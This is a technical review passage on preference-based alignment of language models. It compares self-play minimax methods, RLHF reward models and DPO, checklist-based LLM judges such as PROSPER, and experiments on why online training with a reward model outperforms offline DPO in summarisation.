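According to Theorem 2.4 in the paper, RLHF with a reward model and DPO, which fits a score implicitly, can both miss the minimax winner. In the example used in the proof, answer A beats B 70% of the time, B always beats C, and C always beats A. The minimax winner gives A and B a probability of 5/12 each and C a probability of 1/6. The proof assumes that the starting policy gives all three answers equal probability and that the reward model, fitted once, scores A, B and C as 0, 1 and 0.

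A Bradley-Terry fit would not produce those scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with unlimited data and pairs chosen uniformly, such a fit ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability of beating another option. The Borda counts here are 0.35 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.5 for C, so C scores higher than A. The theorem's conclusion still holds, because a policy trained on such scores produces C more often than A, while the minimax winner produces A two and a half times as often as C. But the theorem covers only a reward model fitted once. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that retraining the reward model often enough on the policy's own answers might reach the minimax winner on average.

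The Borda result also corrects the paper's statement that reward models are akin to picking a Copeland winner. A Copeland winner is usually defined as the option that wins the most head-to-head contests. In the example, each answer wins one contest, so all three tie, yet the paper names B as the unique Copeland winner. The paper's formula adds up the preference values, including their margins, so it is a Borda-type score.

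The two rules can disagree even when preferences don't form a circle. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two people prefer red to green to blue, and three prefer blue to red to green. Blue beats each other colour by three votes to two, so it is both the Copeland winner and the minimax winner. Red has the highest Borda count, because everyone prefers it to green. Maura-Rivero and colleagues simulated 2,048 comparisons from this population and used them to train Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a favourite colour. With RLHF the model nearly always answered red, and with SPO it nearly always answered blue. When they removed green from the choices, RLHF switched to blue.

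SPO's reward is also an average win rate, but the opponents change as the policy does. If the policy starts by naming each colour equally often, red gets the highest reward at first because it beats green so often. The policy then names green less and less, and once green falls below 20% of answers, blue gets a higher reward than red.

### Is a mixture what raters want?

Maximal lotteries, the subject of *Jackpot!*, are the same as minimax winners. When the three groups' preferences formed a circle, Gemma trained with SPO named each colour about 33% of the time, while RLHF made it settle on one arbitrary colour. Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider the even mixture better aligned. They cite a theorem that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies probabilistic versions of the fairness conditions in Arrow's theorem. No ordinary voting rule can satisfy all the original conditions together.

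But a minimax winner does not solve the problem of evenly split raters. If exactly half prefer A to B, every mixture of the two is a minimax winner, including always answering A. If 51% prefer A, the only minimax winner is always answering A, and the other 49% never get the answer they prefer. A small error in estimating the split can therefore still switch the policy from always answering A to always answering B, just as with a reward model.

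When the mixture is unique, its proportions can look strange. In a case of the kind Swamy and colleagues used in their three-option test, suppose 60% of people care only that B is better than C, 20% only that C is better than A, and 20% only that A is better than B. The minimax winner is 60% A, 20% B and 20% C. It mostly produces A, on which the largest group has no opinion, and it produces B, which that group prefers to C, no more often than C. This mixture is hard to beat in a vote, but its proportions do not match the support for each answer.

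Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, showed that changing the payoff would not fix this in general. No smooth payoff computed from pairwise preferences can guarantee a unique solution that matches a chosen spread of answers, even if the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters perfectly. In the game's favour, they proved that, barring exact ties, its solution stays within the smallest set of answers that all beat every answer outside the set. The solution is the overall winner whenever one exists, even if a learned preference function gets the margins wrong, as long as it gets the winner of each pair right. If there is no overall winner, the solution is always a mixture, as *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) had already shown for the standard payoff.

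Whether people want a mixture also depends on why they disagree. Maura-Rivero and colleagues note that an answer suited to a comedy show may be out of place at work. If raters had different settings in mind, a model should determine which one applies instead of randomising.

### From robots to language models

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), written at about the same time as the SPO paper, frames the problem as the same game. Its algorithm, Nash-MD, trains a policy against a blend of its current and past versions. In small problems, the latest policy converges without averaging over rounds, but to the solution of a modified game that penalises departures from a reference policy. The SPO theorems apply to the original game, hold for any no-regret algorithm and cover tasks with many steps. Nash-MD was tested on text summarisation, and SPO on simulated control. In 2024, other researchers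 adapted self-play to language models by combining it with several existing training methods, including REBEL, which Swamy co-developed.

Swamy's later work turned to LLM judges, language models that compare answers in place of human raters. These judges' preferences are often circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Sutawika, Swamy and colleagues (2026), in *Gained In Translation*, used an LLM judge to improve mathematical reasoning in 18 languages. Their method, SP3F, first trains a model on translations of English solutions. The model then writes eight answers to each question, a judge compares all 28 pairs, and each answer's win rate becomes part of its reward, along with automatic checks of the final answer, format and language. The judge also receives the English solution, so it only has to decide which answer is closer to that solution. This made its preferences less circular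 and, when both final answers were wrong, raised its accuracy at spotting the better reasoning from 47% to 60%.

The resulting model averaged 61.9% across four tests, compared with 55.9% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which started from the same base model and used about eight times as much post-training data. Training with the automatic checks alone reached 57.8%, so the judge accounts for only part of that lead. Adding the judge raised scores on the two mathematics tests by 7 and 12 points but slightly lowered scores on reading comprehension and general knowledge. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of self-play, because none compares using win rates with using a fitted score.

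Judges often work from a checklist, such as whether an answer is accurate and brief. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, a project that Swamy proposed, found that asking about each item separately reduced the circularity in a judge's preferences but did not eliminate it. Using separate criteria also breaks SPO's guarantee. Suppose answer X is more accurate and answer Y is briefer. A learner that sees its opponent's mixture first can copy it and win half the time on both criteria. A learner that has to choose first can do no better than an even mixture of X and Y. An opponent can then hold it to a 25% win rate, counting ties as half a win, by always playing Y and having the answers judged on brevity. Choosing first is therefore a disadvantage, so the minimax theorem, on which SPO's guarantee relies, no longer holds.

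The mathematician David Blackwell studied games with several payoffs in 1956, asking whether a player can keep all of them within a target range. A Blackwell winner is a policy whose win rates come as close as possible to a target on every criterion, whatever the opponent does. PROSPER, the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues developed, looks for a milder version in which the opponent pays a penalty for straying from the starting model. The penalty gives the opponent's best reply a simple formula:

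opponent's probability of y ∝ (starting model's probability of y) × e^(−w(y)/β),

where w(y) is the learner's win rate against y on the chosen criterion and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.5, an answer that always beats the learner gets about seven times the weight of an equally likely one that always loses. Since the formula supplies the opponent, there is no second model to train. For each prompt, PROSPER finds the checklist item on which the learner does worst against this opponent, and shifts probability towards answers that do better on it.

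After T rounds, at least one of the policies the algorithm has produced is within order √(1/T) + √(Cε) of the best achievable worst-case value. Here ε is the error of the update step, and C is the largest factor by which the ideal policy increases any answer's probability relative to the starting model. If a good answer has to become 1,000 times more likely, C is at least 1,000, and the update must be very accurate for the guarantee to be useful.

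Zhang and colleagues used PROSPER to fine-tune Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Their judge preferred the larger fine-tuned model's answers to the original model's about three quarters of the time, and to those from RLCF, an earlier method that combines checklist scores into a weighted total, about two thirds of the time. A different judge, GPT-5-mini, scored the benchmarks below. The "single verdict" version of PROSPER uses one overall judgement on the whole checklist.

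| 7-billion-parameter model | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.4 | 44.2 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| RLCF | 42.5 | 43.9 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| PROSPER, single verdict | 44.2 | 42.0 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 46.1 | 55.4 | 37.6 |

Keeping the criteria separate helped on Arena-Hard, a test of general chat, although the gain over the original model shrinks from 6.8 points to 1.9 after the adjustment for style. On AlpacaEval, which tests instruction following, the single verdict did just as well, so PROSPER's large lead over RLCF there must come mostly from something other than separate criteria. It may come from comparing answers in pairs, since RLCF's judge scores each answer on its own.

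## Why training a reward model first can beat learning directly from the data

Self-play avoids giving each answer a single score, but many leading developers still train a reward model and then run RL against it. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) asks why this two-stage method works so well. Its success is puzzling because the reward model learns only from comparisons that raters have already made. During RL, the language model writes new answers that no human judges, and the reward model scores them by extrapolating from those comparisons. By the data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, processing data can lose information about its source but cannot add any. Training the language model directly on the comparisons should therefore work at least as well.

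The usual argument for interaction does not apply either. A robot that drifts off course can learn to steer back, but a language model normally cannot delete a token it has written, and its "environment" only adds each new token to the text.

### Direct preference optimization

The best-known direct method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023. It is an offline method, meaning that it trains the policy on a fixed dataset, whereas online methods score the policy's own fresh samples. If y⁺ is the preferred answer in a comparison and y⁻ the rejected one, DPO looks for the policy π that minimises

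−Σ log sigmoid( β · [ log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)) ] ).

The sum runs over all comparisons, π_ref is a reference policy (usually the model before preference training), and β sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a log ratio of probabilities in place of the reward. If β = 1 and training has doubled the probability of y⁺ and halved that of y⁻, the term in brackets is log 4, and the policy in effect predicts that raters will prefer y⁺ 80% of the time.

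### When the two methods agree

Under ideal conditions, training a reward model first produces the same policy as training directly on the data. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers and raters prefer A to B 75% of the time. A reward model that fits these comparisons scores A higher than B by log 3, or about 1.1 points. The RL step then maximises the average score plus the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to e^score, so A gets 3/(3 + 1) = 75%. Direct training adjusts the policy's probabilities until they predict the comparisons, which also gives A 75%.

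The general proof in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* works the same way. Any policy π defines a reward function, r(y) = log π(y), which is the sum of the log probabilities of the answer's tokens. Suppose the reward model can represent all functions of this form and no others. The reward function that best fits the comparisons is then log π̂, where π̂ is the policy that best fits them. RL with a reward for entropy turns this into a policy proportional to e^(log π̂), which is π̂ again. If the RL step instead penalises departures from a reference policy, the result is the DPO policy, provided that the policy class also contains the best policies among all possible ones.

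The theorem holds for any number of comparisons, however poorly they cover the possible answers, but it assumes that both methods optimise perfectly and that the reward and policy classes match. In real systems the classes come close to matching, because developers often build the reward model from the same network as the policy, replacing the layer that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a score.

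### A controlled comparison

Swamy and colleagues tested whether the two methods also give the same results in practice. They trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarise forum posts from the TL;DR dataset in at most 53 tokens. For both methods, they started from the same fine-tuned model, used the same set of about 93,000 human comparisons, and trained the policy with the DPO loss and the same settings.

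The two methods differed only in their training pairs. Offline DPO used the human comparisons directly. Online DPO first used those comparisons to train a reward model. The policy then generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became the training pair. The policy generated all its samples in one batch before DPO training, so this is a more limited form of online learning than standard RL, which keeps drawing new samples. GPT-4o then judged each model's summaries against human-written ones on 600 posts. The table gives each model's win rate, averaged over three training runs.

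| Model size | Starting model | Offline DPO | Offline DPO, two passes | Online DPO from starting model | Online DPO from offline model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 26.2 | 49.7 | 52.2 | 56.1 | 59.3 |
| 2.8 billion | 30.5 | 54.9 | not reported | 60.8 | 59.4 |

With the same number of training steps, online DPO leads by about 6 points at both sizes after one round and by 7 points after two. A single win rate on 600 posts has a sampling error of about 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

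In the 2025 version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy and colleagues reported a larger gap of 10 to 12 points, which stayed roughly constant as they varied the amount of preference data. The thesis omits this comparison. The 2025 version also includes a check that does not depend on GPT-4o. In that check, a round of online DPO improved the offline model's score on the underlying objective, which combines fit to the comparisons with closeness to the reference policy.

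### Five other explanations

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) concluded that feedback on a policy's own answers is inherently more useful than feedback on a fixed dataset. Swamy and colleagues object that the feedback comes from a reward model trained on that same dataset. Given the reward model, one could in principle compute the best policy by dynamic programming without sampling any answers, so the samples add no new information about human preferences. But nobody can run that computation over all possible texts, so sampling may still help in practice to find a good policy.

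Another explanation is coverage, or how much of what the policy might write appears in the comparisons. In *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), Song, Swamy and colleagues proved that offline methods such as DPO need broader coverage than online ones to keep the policy close to its reference. Suppose the data compare only answers A and B. A policy that produces A 60% of the time, B 20% and an unseen answer C 20% has the same DPO loss as one that produces them 6%, 2% and 92% of the time, because the ratio of A to B is the same. An online method would sample C and could penalise it.

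Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes to the gap but doubt that it is the full explanation. Adding a penalty measured on fresh samples to DPO did not close the gap completely. SimPO, which has no explicit reference policy, does well on several benchmarks, and online methods also win on some tasks where staying close to the reference matters little. Swamy and colleagues also point out that both sides of their own experiment used the same form of regularisation. This last argument is weak, since the 2024 theorem is about the same penalty working less well on offline data.

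Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued that offline training is a harder optimisation problem, with more poor solutions to get stuck in. Their experiments compared DPO with a different online algorithm, whereas Swamy and colleagues used the same loss for both methods. Swamy and colleagues also considered a subtler version of the argument, that redundant samples make the search easier, just as extra digits make a Sudoku easier even when the original ones already determine the answer. To test this, they nearly tripled the number of posts used for online training. The win rate barely rose, from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger. The test did not show whether the best and worst of 25 summaries are easier to learn from than the pairs that human raters compared.

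Another explanation might be that reward models benefit more than policies from varied data. To test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset, using only summaries by the starting model and having GPT-4o choose the winners. If variety explained the gap between online and offline DPO, the gap should have shrunk. Offline DPO won 56.8% of comparisons, and a further round of online DPO raised this to 65.2%. Swamy and colleagues count this gain, almost as large as before, as evidence against the explanation. But online DPO from the starting model reached only 58.8%, so at equal training its lead over offline DPO fell from about 6 points to 2. They find this unsurprising, because the reward model was only relabelling the same kind of summaries. The smaller lead would also fit if much of the original advantage came from training on the policy's own answers. The change of labeller complicates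 either reading, since GPT-4o also judged the comparisons.

The last alternative explanation is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers, as Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) implicitly assumed. Swamy and colleagues' experiments support this claim. They compared a separate reward model with DPO's log ratio and a version of that ratio without the reference policy, both computed from a policy's own probabilities. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the likelihood of held-out human choices was 0.593 under the reward model, 0.567 under the version without a reference and 0.526 under DPO. The order was the same for the larger model, and also when the scores were used to pick the best of 25 new summaries. But the reward model was already better on comparisons like those in its training data, which better generalisation to unfamiliar answers does not explain.

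### Simple rewards and complex policies

Swamy and colleagues propose that summarization has a generation-verification gap, meaning that judging a summary is simpler than writing a good one. They also argue that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complex ones, and that RL on a simple reward model returns only policies that are optimal for simple rewards. They conclude that the two-stage method needs less data to find a good policy because it chooses from a much smaller set of policies than direct training does.

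In the thesis, Swamy illustrates the gap with a maze. A reward function only has to specify where the goal is, while a policy has to specify how to get there from every cell. Suppose the maze has 100 cells and the learner has a map. There are 100 possible goals, but 4^99 policies, or about 4 × 10^59, that pick one of four directions in each of the 99 cells other than the goal. If shortest routes are unique, only 100 policies are optimal for some goal. A learner that first infers the goal and then computes the route chooses among those 100, while one that fits the directions themselves needs comparisons that show which way to go in every cell.

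DPO is like the second learner. In the optimal policy for RLHF's objective, the log probability of each possible next token equals its Q-value, up to a constant shared by all the possible tokens at that point in the text. Fitting the policy therefore means learning the long-term consequences of each token, while a reward model only has to score the finished answer.

Swamy argues that rewards can need less data than policies because the number of examples required depends on the complexity of the function being learned as well as on the size of the class. Class size alone doesn't explain the difference, since under the equivalence theorem each reward function corresponds to exactly one policy. A large network can learn a simple function from few examples even though it could represent far more complicated ones. The argument would fail if the learner stored a separate number for every state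 and action, because the reward table and the policy table would then be the same size.

A further theorem shows that the two-stage method gives the same result as direct training restricted to policies that are optimal for simple rewards, provided the policy class contains the optimal policy for every simple reward and RL finds it exactly. There is no obvious way to impose that restriction directly. RL imposes it by computing the policy from the reward, which takes more computation but needs fewer human judgements. The condition is weaker than a full match between the two classes, but real training satisfies it only approximately, and one batch of online DPO is a rough substitute for exact RL.

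The evidence for the other premises is indirect. Swamy and colleagues tested whether judging summaries is simple by using reward models of different sizes to pick the best of up to 25 summaries. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters did nearly as well as one with 6.9 billion, even when the larger network had written the summaries. This fits the premise, although the larger reward model may have had too little data to show an advantage. They rely on a wide literature about deep learning for the claim that networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, and did not measure how complex their own reward models and policies were.

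### Two tests of the explanation

If the generation-verification gap explains the online advantage, the advantage should disappear on tasks without such a gap. Swamy and colleagues first tested this by asking for two-word summaries, which are easier to generate. GPT-4o supplied the comparisons and reference summaries and judged the results. A round of online DPO raised the offline model's win rate from 21.9% to 23.2% on two-word summaries, compared with a rise from 49.7% to 59.3% on full summaries.

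Next they made verification harder by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. To reproduce this score exactly, a reward model would have to reconstruct the human summary, which the learner never sees, and a model that could do that could also generate the summary itself. A further round of online DPO did not improve on offline DPO, scoring 0.352 against 0.354. A second pass of offline DPO reached 0.358, so there was still room to improve.

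Both results match the prediction, but each could have another cause. Two-word summaries can't differ much, so the best and worst of 25 samples may have been nearly the same. In the ROUGE-L test, a reward model without access to the reference may be inaccurate, and online training with an inaccurate reward model should fail under almost any theory. The offline learner in that test also trained on the best and worst of 25 summaries by the starting model, so its data was much like the online learner's.

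The 2025 result on dataset size is harder to interpret. The gap between the two methods stayed roughly constant over the sizes tested, though it should vanish with unlimited data because the comparisons would then determine the policy completely. Swamy and colleagues suggest that the data were still far from enough to determine the policy. This is plausible, but a shrinking gap would have been stronger evidence.

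They also compare their explanation to the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which implies that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. This is only an analogy, because the conjecture is about how computing time grows with the size of a problem, while the claim about RLHF is about how many comparisons a network needs.

The experiments cover one main task, train policies of at most 2.8 billion parameters, and rely mostly on a single judge. Swamy and colleagues cite related findings on reasoning by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) and Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) as further support. In many reasoning tasks, however, a program checks each new answer against a known solution. This gives RL new information, so its success there is less puzzling.

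In 2025, Razin, Wang and colleagues studied how the spread of a reward model's scores affects RL. The spread cannot explain the gap in the summarisation experiments, because DPO was trained only on which summary ranked higher, not on the scores. In *RL's Razor*, also from 2025, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal explain why a model forgets less of what it could already do when it is trained with RL than with supervised fine-tuning, but a model could forget less without learning the new task any better.

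### From inverse RL to RLHF

In 2000, long before RLHF, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell argued for inverse RL over behavioural cloning on the grounds that rewards are simpler than policies. RLHF also learns a reward first, but from comparisons instead of demonstrations. Ng and Russell implicitly assumed that there are far fewer candidate rewards than candidate policies, which no longer holds when the reward model is as large as the policy. Swamy instead claims that even large networks need less data to learn simple functions than complex ones.

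If this explanation is right, developers with a limited budget for human judgements should spend it on training reward models wherever answers are easier to judge than to produce. Reward models should also have a larger advantage on tasks that need longer planning, such as extended conversations, work by software agents and robotics. The results for SAILOR, a robot-learning system that plans with a learned reward, are consistent with this prediction, but the summarisation experiments do not test it.

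Swamy and colleagues suggest in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that models that compare two answers, like the preference function in SPO, may make better verifiers, since single scores cannot capture circular preferences.
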